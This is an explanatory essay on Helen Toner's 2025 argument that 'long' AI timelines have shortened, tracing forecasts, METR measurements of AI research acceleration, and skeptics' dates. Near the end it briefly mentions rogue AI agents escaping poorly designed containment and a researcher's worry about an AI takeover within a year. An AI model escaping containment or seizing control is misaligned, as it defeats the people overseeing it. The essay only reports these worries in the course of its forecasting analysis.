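# Helen Toner's essay "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short"

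## What does Toner's essay argue?

*"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* is an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, about forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human beings. She published it on 1 April 2025 as the first post of a newsletter, *Rising Tide*. She argues that many people known for expecting human-level AI late now expect it within a decade or two, roughly when people known for expecting it early used to expect it. She thinks this is reason enough to start preparing, whichever group turns out to be right.

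Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. She has worked there since it was founded in 2019 and was its director of strategy and foundational research grants when the essay appeared. CSET made her interim executive director that September, and its website now lists her as executive director. Earlier, she advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and then lived in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI. She is best known for serving on OpenAI's board, which she joined in 2021. She was one of the directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and she left the board after he returned a few days later.

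### The terms

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a particular level of ability or have a particular effect. People who expect this soon have "short" timelines, and people who expect it later have "long" ones. Neither word has ever referred to a fixed number of years, and the essay is about how much their meaning has changed.

Forecasters also differ in what they are predicting. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and human-level AI both roughly mean a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Superintelligence means a system well beyond human ability in that work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the examples of an AI that has put half of all people permanently out of work, or one that has doubled the rate of technological progress.

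A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Its 80% interval is the range of years that the forecaster gives an 80% chance of containing the event, usually with a 10% chance that it happens earlier and a 10% chance that it happens later. The median and the interval can give very different impressions of the same forecast. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, for example, while his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Someone who says "within 20 years" might mean their median or the early end of the range they think possible, so it helps to ask which.

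Toner mostly avoids the term "AGI" because experts use it in such different ways that she thinks it confuses more than it clarifies. She writes "advanced AI" or "human-level AI" instead, knowing that these sound vaguer, and calls the vagueness "a feature, not a bug". The phrase "human-level" leads readers to ask "human-level at what?", how anyone would measure it, or whether the threshold means anything. Toner welcomes these questions, as long as nobody uses them to deny that AI systems are getting steadily more capable.

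Ord defends loose terms, including AGI, by comparing them to a cloud that hikers are climbing towards. The hikers will never be able to name the minute they entered it, but it was still sensible to rope themselves together beforehand. He grants that such terms get less useful near the boundary, and by early 2026 the boundary was close enough for a piece in *Nature* to argue that existing systems already counted as AGI. A loose term does little harm when deciding whether to prepare, which is the question Toner cares about. It does more harm when comparing forecasts, as Toner's argument does, because two people who both say "20 years" may mean quite different events.

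### The debate before ChatGPT

Toner begins by saying that it used to be bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century, and that the claim needed strong evidence. Her example is a 2016 Open Philanthropy post that took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036.

She then describes two camps as they stood before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People with short timelines said there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start immediately on safety research, international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, and security at the leading companies, because this work could take years or decades.

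Their opponents answered that there was no evidence that AI would become very advanced in, say, the next 30 years. They argued that people could therefore ignore worries about advanced AI for now and should focus on the harms that much simpler systems were already causing, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Some dismissed the whole subject for good as "science fiction", while others thought it could wait.

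Toner says that the debate "made sense", without saying who was right. In her account, one side argued that an enormously consequential technology might be a couple of decades away, and the other replied that it was not, so preparing would be a waste of time. The rest of the essay depends on this generous reading of both camps. If they really were disagreeing about dates, then they agreed, at least tacitly, that a technology like this *would* deserve preparation if it were only a couple of decades away.

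### What has changed

The second half of the essay describes how timelines have shortened. In Ord's summary, the short camp now includes company leaders who think genius-level AI is almost certain within five years, and many staunch members of the long camp now say 10 or 20 years.

| | Before ChatGPT | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" timelines | perhaps 10 to 20 years | about 5 years or less |
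| "Long" timelines | no sign of it for 30 years, if it comes this century at all | 10 or 20 years |

Toner argues that people now call a timeline to advanced AI "long" when they would once have called it "short". Someone who said "maybe 15 years" sounded like an enthusiast in 2016 but like a sceptic in 2025. Her complaint is in the essay's subtitle, "The prospect of reaching human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring".

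If anything the table understates the shift. The old short camp was asserting only a real chance, and the Open Philanthropy post was content to defend 10% over twenty years. Somebody who today gives 20 years as a median is putting the chance at 50% over the same span. On that reading a cautious forecaster in 2025 was a good deal more confident of human-level AI within two decades than the supposedly bold forecasters of 2016 needed to be. (If "10 or 20 years" is a loose figure of speech and not a median, the comparison is weaker.)

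People with long timelines used to justify ignoring advanced AI by saying it was too far off to be worth anyone's time. Someone who now expects it in 15 years can no longer give that reason, because both sides once treated AI arriving that soon as worth preparing for. Bias and surveillance still deserve work. But someone who wants to work only on them now needs a different argument, such as that early preparation would be useless or that human-level AI would change much less than people suppose. The essay's point about dates does not answer either of those arguments.

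Summaries of the essay rely on the phrase "science fiction", which Toner uses to describe how some of the long-timelines camp dismissed the subject in the old debate. The stronger claim that this dismissal has become "increasingly untenable" comes from an AI-generated abstract of the essay. It follows from her argument if "science fiction" means something too remote to plan for. The reaction was still common that spring. Four days before the essay came out, Fortune (2025) quoted the academic Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saying that talk of super-AI sets off a kind of "immune reaction" among politicians and the public because it sounds like science fiction.

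Similarly, Toner's opening sentence says that the burden of proof "used to" be on anyone who expected human-level AI before 2050, which implies that it no longer is. That doesn't mean the burden has shifted to people who expect it later. A person can think that nobody has proved anything about 2040 and still see a good case for preparing, just as a town near a volcano prepares without proof of an eruption.

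### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Before ChatGPT, people who opposed preparing for human-level AI did so mainly because they saw no sign of it arriving within about 30 years. (A factual claim, about the history of a debate.)
2. Many people with long timelines now expect it within 10 or 20 years. (A factual claim, about what forecasters believe.)
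3. Useful preparation can take years or decades. (A factual claim, though a hard one to check in advance.)
4. A technology this consequential deserves preparation once there is a real chance of its arriving within a couple of decades. (A judgment.)
5. Therefore preparation should start now, even if the people with long timelines are right.

The second premise is about what forecasters believe, and no premise in the list states that their forecasts are correct. The reader therefore has to trust the forecasters a little to conclude that the event has a real chance of happening. Toner makes this easier by citing people known for their skepticism. When they move their predictions earlier, it is harder to attribute the new dates to enthusiasm or to a company's need for investors.

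A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a link post titled *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, wanted Toner's claim that long timelines have shortened to be narrowed to people she knows about in tech circles. The commenter reported that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon take their jobs, and they had laughed audibly and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, and added that tech people might not know physics. This is only one anecdote, and the physicists were probably never part of the debate Toner describes, so it doesn't contradict her account of that debate's long side, but it is a reason not to read the essay as a report on what experts in general believe.

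The argument depends heavily on the premise about lead times. If the world could get ready in three years, someone who expected human-level AI in 20 could reasonably wait 17 years before starting to prepare. Ord gives some evidence that preparation takes longer than that. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before writing, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also doubts that waiting would make the dates much clearer, since he expects the uncertainty to last until events are already under way, when only blunt responses are left.

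A reader can accept every fact in the argument and still reject the remaining step, the judgment about what deserves preparation. In the same Fortune article, Ó hÉigeartaigh defended a version of that judgment based on the stakes alone, without a forecast. He argued that AGI would be the biggest thing ever to happen even if it emerges much later than company leaders say, and that people would put some time into planning for a chance of aliens by 2030 or of another giant pandemic. Toner's version adds a date, which makes it more pressing but also easier to attack, because predicted dates can slip.

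### What Toner does not claim

Toner does not claim that human-level AI is certain, or that it is due within five years. She is easily mistaken for someone with short timelines because she is a former OpenAI director who writes that timelines have gotten "crazy short." In *Helen Toner* (2025), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution recorded while the essay was still a draft, host Nathan Labenz asked whether she had always been a relatively short-timelines person. She said no, and that she still did not know whether she was one, since the standards had changed so much.

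Toner explained that she probably did count as having short timelines when she began working on AI around 2016, because she thought it plausible that somebody would build very advanced systems in the next couple of decades. By 2025 the label meant something like expecting superintelligence before the end of the 2020s, which was both a more extreme event and a closer date. She felt "much more uncertain" about that claim, so she no longer identified with the label, though her own position had hardly changed. She thought advanced AI was likely enough to warrant a lot of thought and preparation, which she distinguished from thinking it very likely in the next three or five years.

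Labenz compared AI safety to scanning the sky for asteroids, and said that an asteroid now seemed to be on its way. Toner replied that she had never thought "this is definitely gonna kill us". She entered the field because she had looked at how large new technologies remake societies, often for better and for worse together, and had come to think that another such change would probably happen in her lifetime. Someone can hold that view whether their median forecast for advanced AI is 2030 or 2045, and the essay's argument doesn't require a stronger one.

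### How the essay circulated

The essay was the first of three posts Toner published in the newsletter's first week. By late July 2025, her archive showed 121 likes for it, compared with 350 for a June post on unresolved debates about AI's future. It spread mostly through other people sharing it. Link posts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk. Both posts introduced Toner by mentioning the OpenAI board crisis, and both quoted the essay only as far as its remark that the old debate was a sensible one, leaving out the turn in the argument that follows. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, recorded an audio version for its series of course readings.

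Some retellings slightly broaden Toner's claim. Ord, writing a year later, still referred only to "many" proponents of long timelines. Labenz, introducing his interview, said everyone's timelines were dramatically shorter than they used to be, though he added that he meant long timelines "in AI circles". BlueDot's blurb says rapid AI progress has moved from a fringe prediction to "mainstream expert consensus", but it also extends the sceptics' dates to "within decades", a forecast that would have surprised almost nobody in 2016.

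## How much had forecasts shortened, and where have they gone since?

Toner's baseline is Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy and was about to make AI risk one of its priorities. He wrote that the only defensible position on timing was very high uncertainty. He was moderately confident that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%.

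He defined transformative AI twice. Loosely, it is AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In more detail, any one of these would count:

- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly human cost.
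- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that drives such a transition itself.

Karnofsky meant this to be an easier target than AGI, since a system could transform the world through a few narrow abilities. Toner paraphrases it as "advanced AI", which blurs the difference. Correcting this would help her case, because Karnofsky would presumably have given human-level AI less than 10%, which would mean forecasts have moved further than her comparison implies.

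Karnofsky found little to go on in surveys and trend lines, so he relied mostly on conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were drawing up a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of human reasoning that machines could not do. The list did not look especially long. No problem on it clearly needed decades of trial and error, and many looked as if they might be solved by extending deep learning, the neural-network method behind recent advances. (In one image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%.) Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. Taken together, the subjective views of the people working on the list pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

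Karnofsky's post is weak evidence about when AI will arrive, as he more or less admits. The advisers were his friends, and he could not document most of the conversations. But he did mean 10% as an actual estimate, since he gave a lower figure, 5% or less, to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat over the same period. The post is much better evidence about the mood in 2016, which is what Toner uses it for.

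Five years later, in *Forecasting transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky gave fuller numbers: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. The first figure looks unchanged, but keeping it there implies a small shift toward shorter timelines. If the yearly odds are constant, someone who gives 10% to a 20-year period and then sees five years pass without the event should give the remaining 15 years 1 − 0.9^(15/20), or about 7.6%. To stay above 10%, they have to raise the yearly odds. Karnofsky's median was still nearly 40 years away, even though he was one of the people urging preparation.

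### Company leaders in early 2025

Amodei, one of those three advisers, went on to run Anthropic. In February 2025 he wrote that AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)", as quoted in Ord's essay for Forethought. In 2016 he had been part of a group whose pooled view was that a change no more dramatic than this had at least a 10% chance of happening within 20 years.

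The heads of the two other leading companies gave less exact forecasts. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term, but he gave no year for it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same month that AGI was probably three to five years away.

All three had a commercial interest in what they were forecasting. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that company heads have every motive to give the shortest timelines they can, and that nobody takes cryptocurrency executives seriously about the future of cryptocurrency. This is a fair reason to discount the timelines these three gave, but not the similar shift among people with no company to fund.

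### Passing time and changed minds

Metaculus is a website that pools predictions from anyone who cares to make them. Over about five years, its community forecast for AGI fell from roughly 50 years away to roughly 5. That sounds like a loss of 45 years of opinion, but some of the fall is just the calendar:

- In 2020, "50 years away" meant 2070.
- In 2025, had nobody changed their mind, 2070 would have been 45 years away. Passing time accounts for 5 of the 45 years.
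- The 2025 forecast was "5 years away", meaning 2030. The move from 2070 to 2030 accounts for the other 40.

So nearly all of the fall is a real change in the forecast. (Some of it may come from different people turning up to forecast, since enthusiasts are likelier to volunteer.)

Forecasts of a fixed date can fail the same test. Someone who has always said "2045" was 29 years from that date in 2016, about where Toner's old sceptics stood. In 2025 they were 20 years from it, which puts them in her new "long" camp, and by 2035 they will be saying "10 years" without having changed their mind. Ord's example of a long timeline in 2025 is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. We can't tell from that figure alone whether Erdil's view had changed.

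Toner's comparison looks weaker when put into calendar years. A sceptic who said in 2016 that advanced AI was at least 30 years away was ruling it out until about 2046. A sceptic who said "10 or 20 years" in 2025 meant 2035 to 2045. The later dates are only a year apart, but 2046 was the earliest date the first sceptic would consider, while 2045 is roughly when the second expects advanced AI to arrive. That is a real shift, though "30 years became 20" is a poor measure of it. The calendar dates weaken the suggestion that new evidence has won the sceptics over, but not the case for preparing, because a technology 20 years away is equally close whether forecasts changed or time passed.

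### Longer, then shorter

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in the same week as Toner's essay. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. For most of the year after publication, AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario.

The usual measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, fast enough to reach eight-hour tasks by August, but this didn't happen. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but without a very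 large jump.

In February 2026, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was roughly 65% as fast as in their scenario. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

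Forecasts then shortened again. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks METR had estimated one new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative, but warned that METR's new estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median up to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. It also raised the estimated pace of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's.

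Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved about two years earlier in roughly eight months, so the passage of time explains none of the change. The shift also shows how much these forecasts can change with a few months of data.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked whose AI forecasts had been right since early 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared his own forecasts with what had happened and with the forecasts of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. His own were rough numbers from an article he had published in March 2025 and formal forecasts he had given from that August to LEAP, a forecasting panel.

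| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
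| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer but also underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. The worst misses were in mathematics. The median researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

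Todd is grading his own forecasts here, and only five of them were formal. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and two were much faster than he expected. The misses also aren't independent. He says he was unsure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he assumed a pace in between. That mistake alone would have made a forecaster too slow on most rows of the table.

Forecasters also did better on 2025 alone, so "almost everyone underestimated it" describes 2026 better than 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Todd's forecast for a full year later was 32%. The survey median was fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

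### METR's assessment and the November revisions

One explanation for the change in forecasts in 2026 is that progress sped up. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, where they interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

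The main measurement behind this is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

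That last guess alarmed people because if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the speed-up can compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote the next day that if it does, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that what it saw often had several plausible interpretations.

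The AI Futures Project revised its dates within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

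Other people have changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought updated strongly towards shorter timelines and more moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over the research.

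Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Much of this burst of revisions traces back to a single report about a single company, so not every new date is a separate piece of evidence.

### From the next 18 months to human-level AI

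A forecaster who did well on Todd's table deserves some trust, but not a great deal, on when human-level AI will arrive. The table tests people's estimates of how fast AI is progressing, but the arrival date also depends on how far AI still has to go, and 18 months of results provide little evidence of that.

In his April revision, Kokotajlo estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months, and he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. Tripling a horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, so that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. Someone who thought the required horizon was 100 times longer would expect to need 6.6 more doublings, which would make their forecast more than two years later. All of these people would make the same predictions for the next 18 months. Lifland and colleagues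 say it is unclear whether *any* finite horizon would be enough, which may help explain why Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Benchmarks may also overstate the length of the tasks AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. A constant 33-fold gap would add a delay of only about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so no fixed delay can account for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that METR's own staff are finding measurement harder as models improve, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), to which the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic contributed.

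Short-range results don't separate forecasters very well either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked back at a 2022 tournament on existential risk and found no significant difference in accuracy between groups of participants. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

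Todd's table is still evidence against long timelines that assumed slow progress in mathematics or coding, because AI has already made the progress they expected to take longer. It is weaker evidence against timelines based on doubts about the wider economy, since Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, and the economic figures show nothing like that yet.

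## Do skeptics really expect human-level AI within twenty years?

Most of the forecasters who moved their dates in 2026 had already expected advanced AI fairly soon, but Toner's title is about the people who hadn't. If those people still think human-level AI is fifty years off, "long" timelines haven't shortened, and the second premise of her argument fails. She later repeated the claim that they have shortened, in a slightly hedged form, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article about people who worry about AI. She said that people had long expected AGI to take many decades, and that most predictions now fall between a few years and 20 years away.

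Several well-known skeptics think there is a real chance of human-level AI within 20 years. Fewer think it is more likely than not, and some reject the 20-year timeline altogether.

### LeCun's dates

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning, and ran AI research at Meta for 12 years. He is also the most prominent critic of the idea that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will reach human level. Yet he has said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", a forecast that would have seemed extremely optimistic in 2016.

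He has also said that it could take much longer. In a 2024 interview about his own research plan, he said "at least a decade and probably much more", because he expected problems that nobody had run into yet. In another interview, he said that it would take five to ten years if "everything goes great", but that this was almost certainly not going to happen. He has advised people to distrust anyone, including him, who claims to have the secret of AGI and promises it within ten years.

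A decade is the short end of LeCun's range. In 2024 he said "probably much more" than a decade, so his median is some way past 2034 and could be 2040 or 2060. Quoting only the short phrase makes it sound as if he expects human-level AI much sooner than he does. Still, his dates support Toner's conclusion better than her title. Her argument requires only a real chance within a couple of decades, and LeCun grants that when he treats ten years as the outcome if his plans work.

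In 2026 he has mostly talked about method. At Davos in January, he said that training LLMs, or training on text alone, would never produce human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In a talk covered by Brown University (2026), he said the industry was betting hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs reaching that level, and called the idea "complete BS". He had left Meta the previous November to start AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion for the company to build "world models", a kind of AI meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

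His main argument is a piece of arithmetic, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out:

- An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. A token is roughly a word and takes about three bytes to store, so the total approaches 100 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

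The arithmetic is right (the second figure comes to 115 terabytes), but raw bytes are a poor measure of what a mind learns. Children born blind receive almost none of that data and still grow up with human-level intelligence. Whatever the comparison shows about text, it can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because a child takes in the same 100 terabytes whether LeCun's world models succeed in five years or fail for forty.

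LeCun is relaxed about AI for reasons that have little to do with timing. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with rogue AI agents came from badly designed containment and were "totally preventable". 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI will advance gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear. He added that today's AI only replays people's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions, because forecasters with short timelines expect AI to speed up its own development through skill at this kind of work.

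LeCun also has a company to fund now, and its selling point is that LLMs will fail. If commercial interest is a reason to discount Altman's and Amodei's dates, it is also a reason to discount LeCun's remarks about LLMs.

### Ten years as pessimism

Other critics of LLMs give fairly near dates too. Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, called LLMs a "dead end" in 2025, but a year earlier he had given a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, which may not mean they would have built it. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta takes its ideas from the brain, thought a machine that thinks like a human was possible in "a matter of a few years, optimistically". Like LeCun, both have their own research programmes, so these dates are partly goals.

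Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led AI at Tesla, illustrates Toner's point. In October 2025, six months after her essay, he said on a podcast that AGI would take about a decade. The audience took him for a doubter, and Fortune (2025) quoted another podcast host saying that the tech community had "whiplash". Karpathy described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but he objected to being read as gloomy and wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

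### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil is easier to classify than LeCun because he gives a median forecast of 20 years from 2025 for AI that can do all remote work. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, Erdil's forecast has moved earlier since 2023, while Kokotajlo's has moved later. Erdil's forecast therefore fits Toner's description of a long timeline that became shorter.

Americans in jobs that people can do from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year, and Erdil puts the worldwide figure at around $20 trillion. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil takes this as a rough date for full automation if nothing slows down, and he gives full automation about a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

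He expects a slowdown, though, as happened to internet companies after 2000. His preferred curve has the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. That would take seven years at a constant growth rate, but 26 if each doubling takes about 43% longer than the one before. Most of the difference between a "short" and a "long" timeline here comes from how much growth is assumed to slow, which nobody can measure in advance.

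Erdil also doubts that AI can greatly speed up its own development without far more computing power and real-world data. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. The 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's November report is much smaller, but it still counts slightly against his view, because he expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy.

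### Outside the window

Some people reject the twenty-year window. Erdil mentions the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks we might have more than 100 years left. Erdil also says that most people in the world would find his own estimate of 20 years aggressive.

Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning team Google Brain, said in February 2026 that AI matching human intelligence was "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, including learning to drive a truck and writing a PhD thesis. He complained that some businesses use easier definitions.

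Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doesn't fit on a scale from short to long timelines. The slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, his project with Sayash Kapoor, give "over decades" as the answer to how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the two also argue that AGI is not a clear threshold and that impact depends on how slowly technology spreads. Narayanan told the EFF, a digital-rights group, that AI will not become much better than human professionals at the vast majority of tasks. A technical breakthrough in 2035 would not refute any of this, so Toner's point about dates has little force against Narayanan, whose case for calm does not depend on advanced AI arriving late.

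Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another famous critic of LLMs, has attacked the evidence for short timelines. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it "misguided" to predict future AI from METR's graph of task lengths. They may well be right, but then human-level AI could arrive either sooner or later than the graph suggests.

One commenter on Toner's essay suspected LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan, Altman and Amodei of wanting to place AGI further in the future to delay testing and regulation. Other readers accuse the company heads among them of shortening their timelines to attract investors. People can infer opposite biases from the same job, so it is better to look at the reasons each forecaster gives.

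### Who gets asked

On the forum's link post for Toner's essay, the commenter who described the laughing physicists was making a point about sampling, that timelines may have shortened only among the people Toner knows. A regular critic on the same forum complains more harshly that believers in short timelines mostly argue with one another about whether AGI is three years away or seven, and mention LeCun mainly to make fun of him. A few quotations from famous skeptics can't answer this criticism, since anyone can find three skeptics who have shortened their timelines.

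Most physicists were never in the debate Toner describes, but that is only a partial reply, because a government deciding whether to prepare should care what informed people think, including those outside the debate.

Outsiders' forecasting record is a better reply. In Todd's comparison of forecasts with results, the public and the superforecasters underestimated AI by more than AI experts did. Those questions covered only the next year or two, so outsiders could still turn out to be right about 2045, but their dismissal is weaker evidence than it was. Surveying researchers chosen for their publications, whatever their opinions, also addresses the objection.

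### What researchers said

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, did this in 2022 and 2023 by contacting people who had published at the leading AI conferences. The second round drew 2,778 responses. The surveyors put two different questions about full automation to different respondents:

| Question | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 2060 | 2047 |
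| When will it be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 2164 | 2116 |

Both medians moved much closer in one year. The first went from 38 years away to 24, and only one of those 14 years is due to the passage of time. This is the best evidence that timelines shortened outside Toner's circle, at least among AI researchers. Forethought's Ord puts the change at about 30%. He also notes that the 80% intervals for the combined forecasts range from years to centuries.

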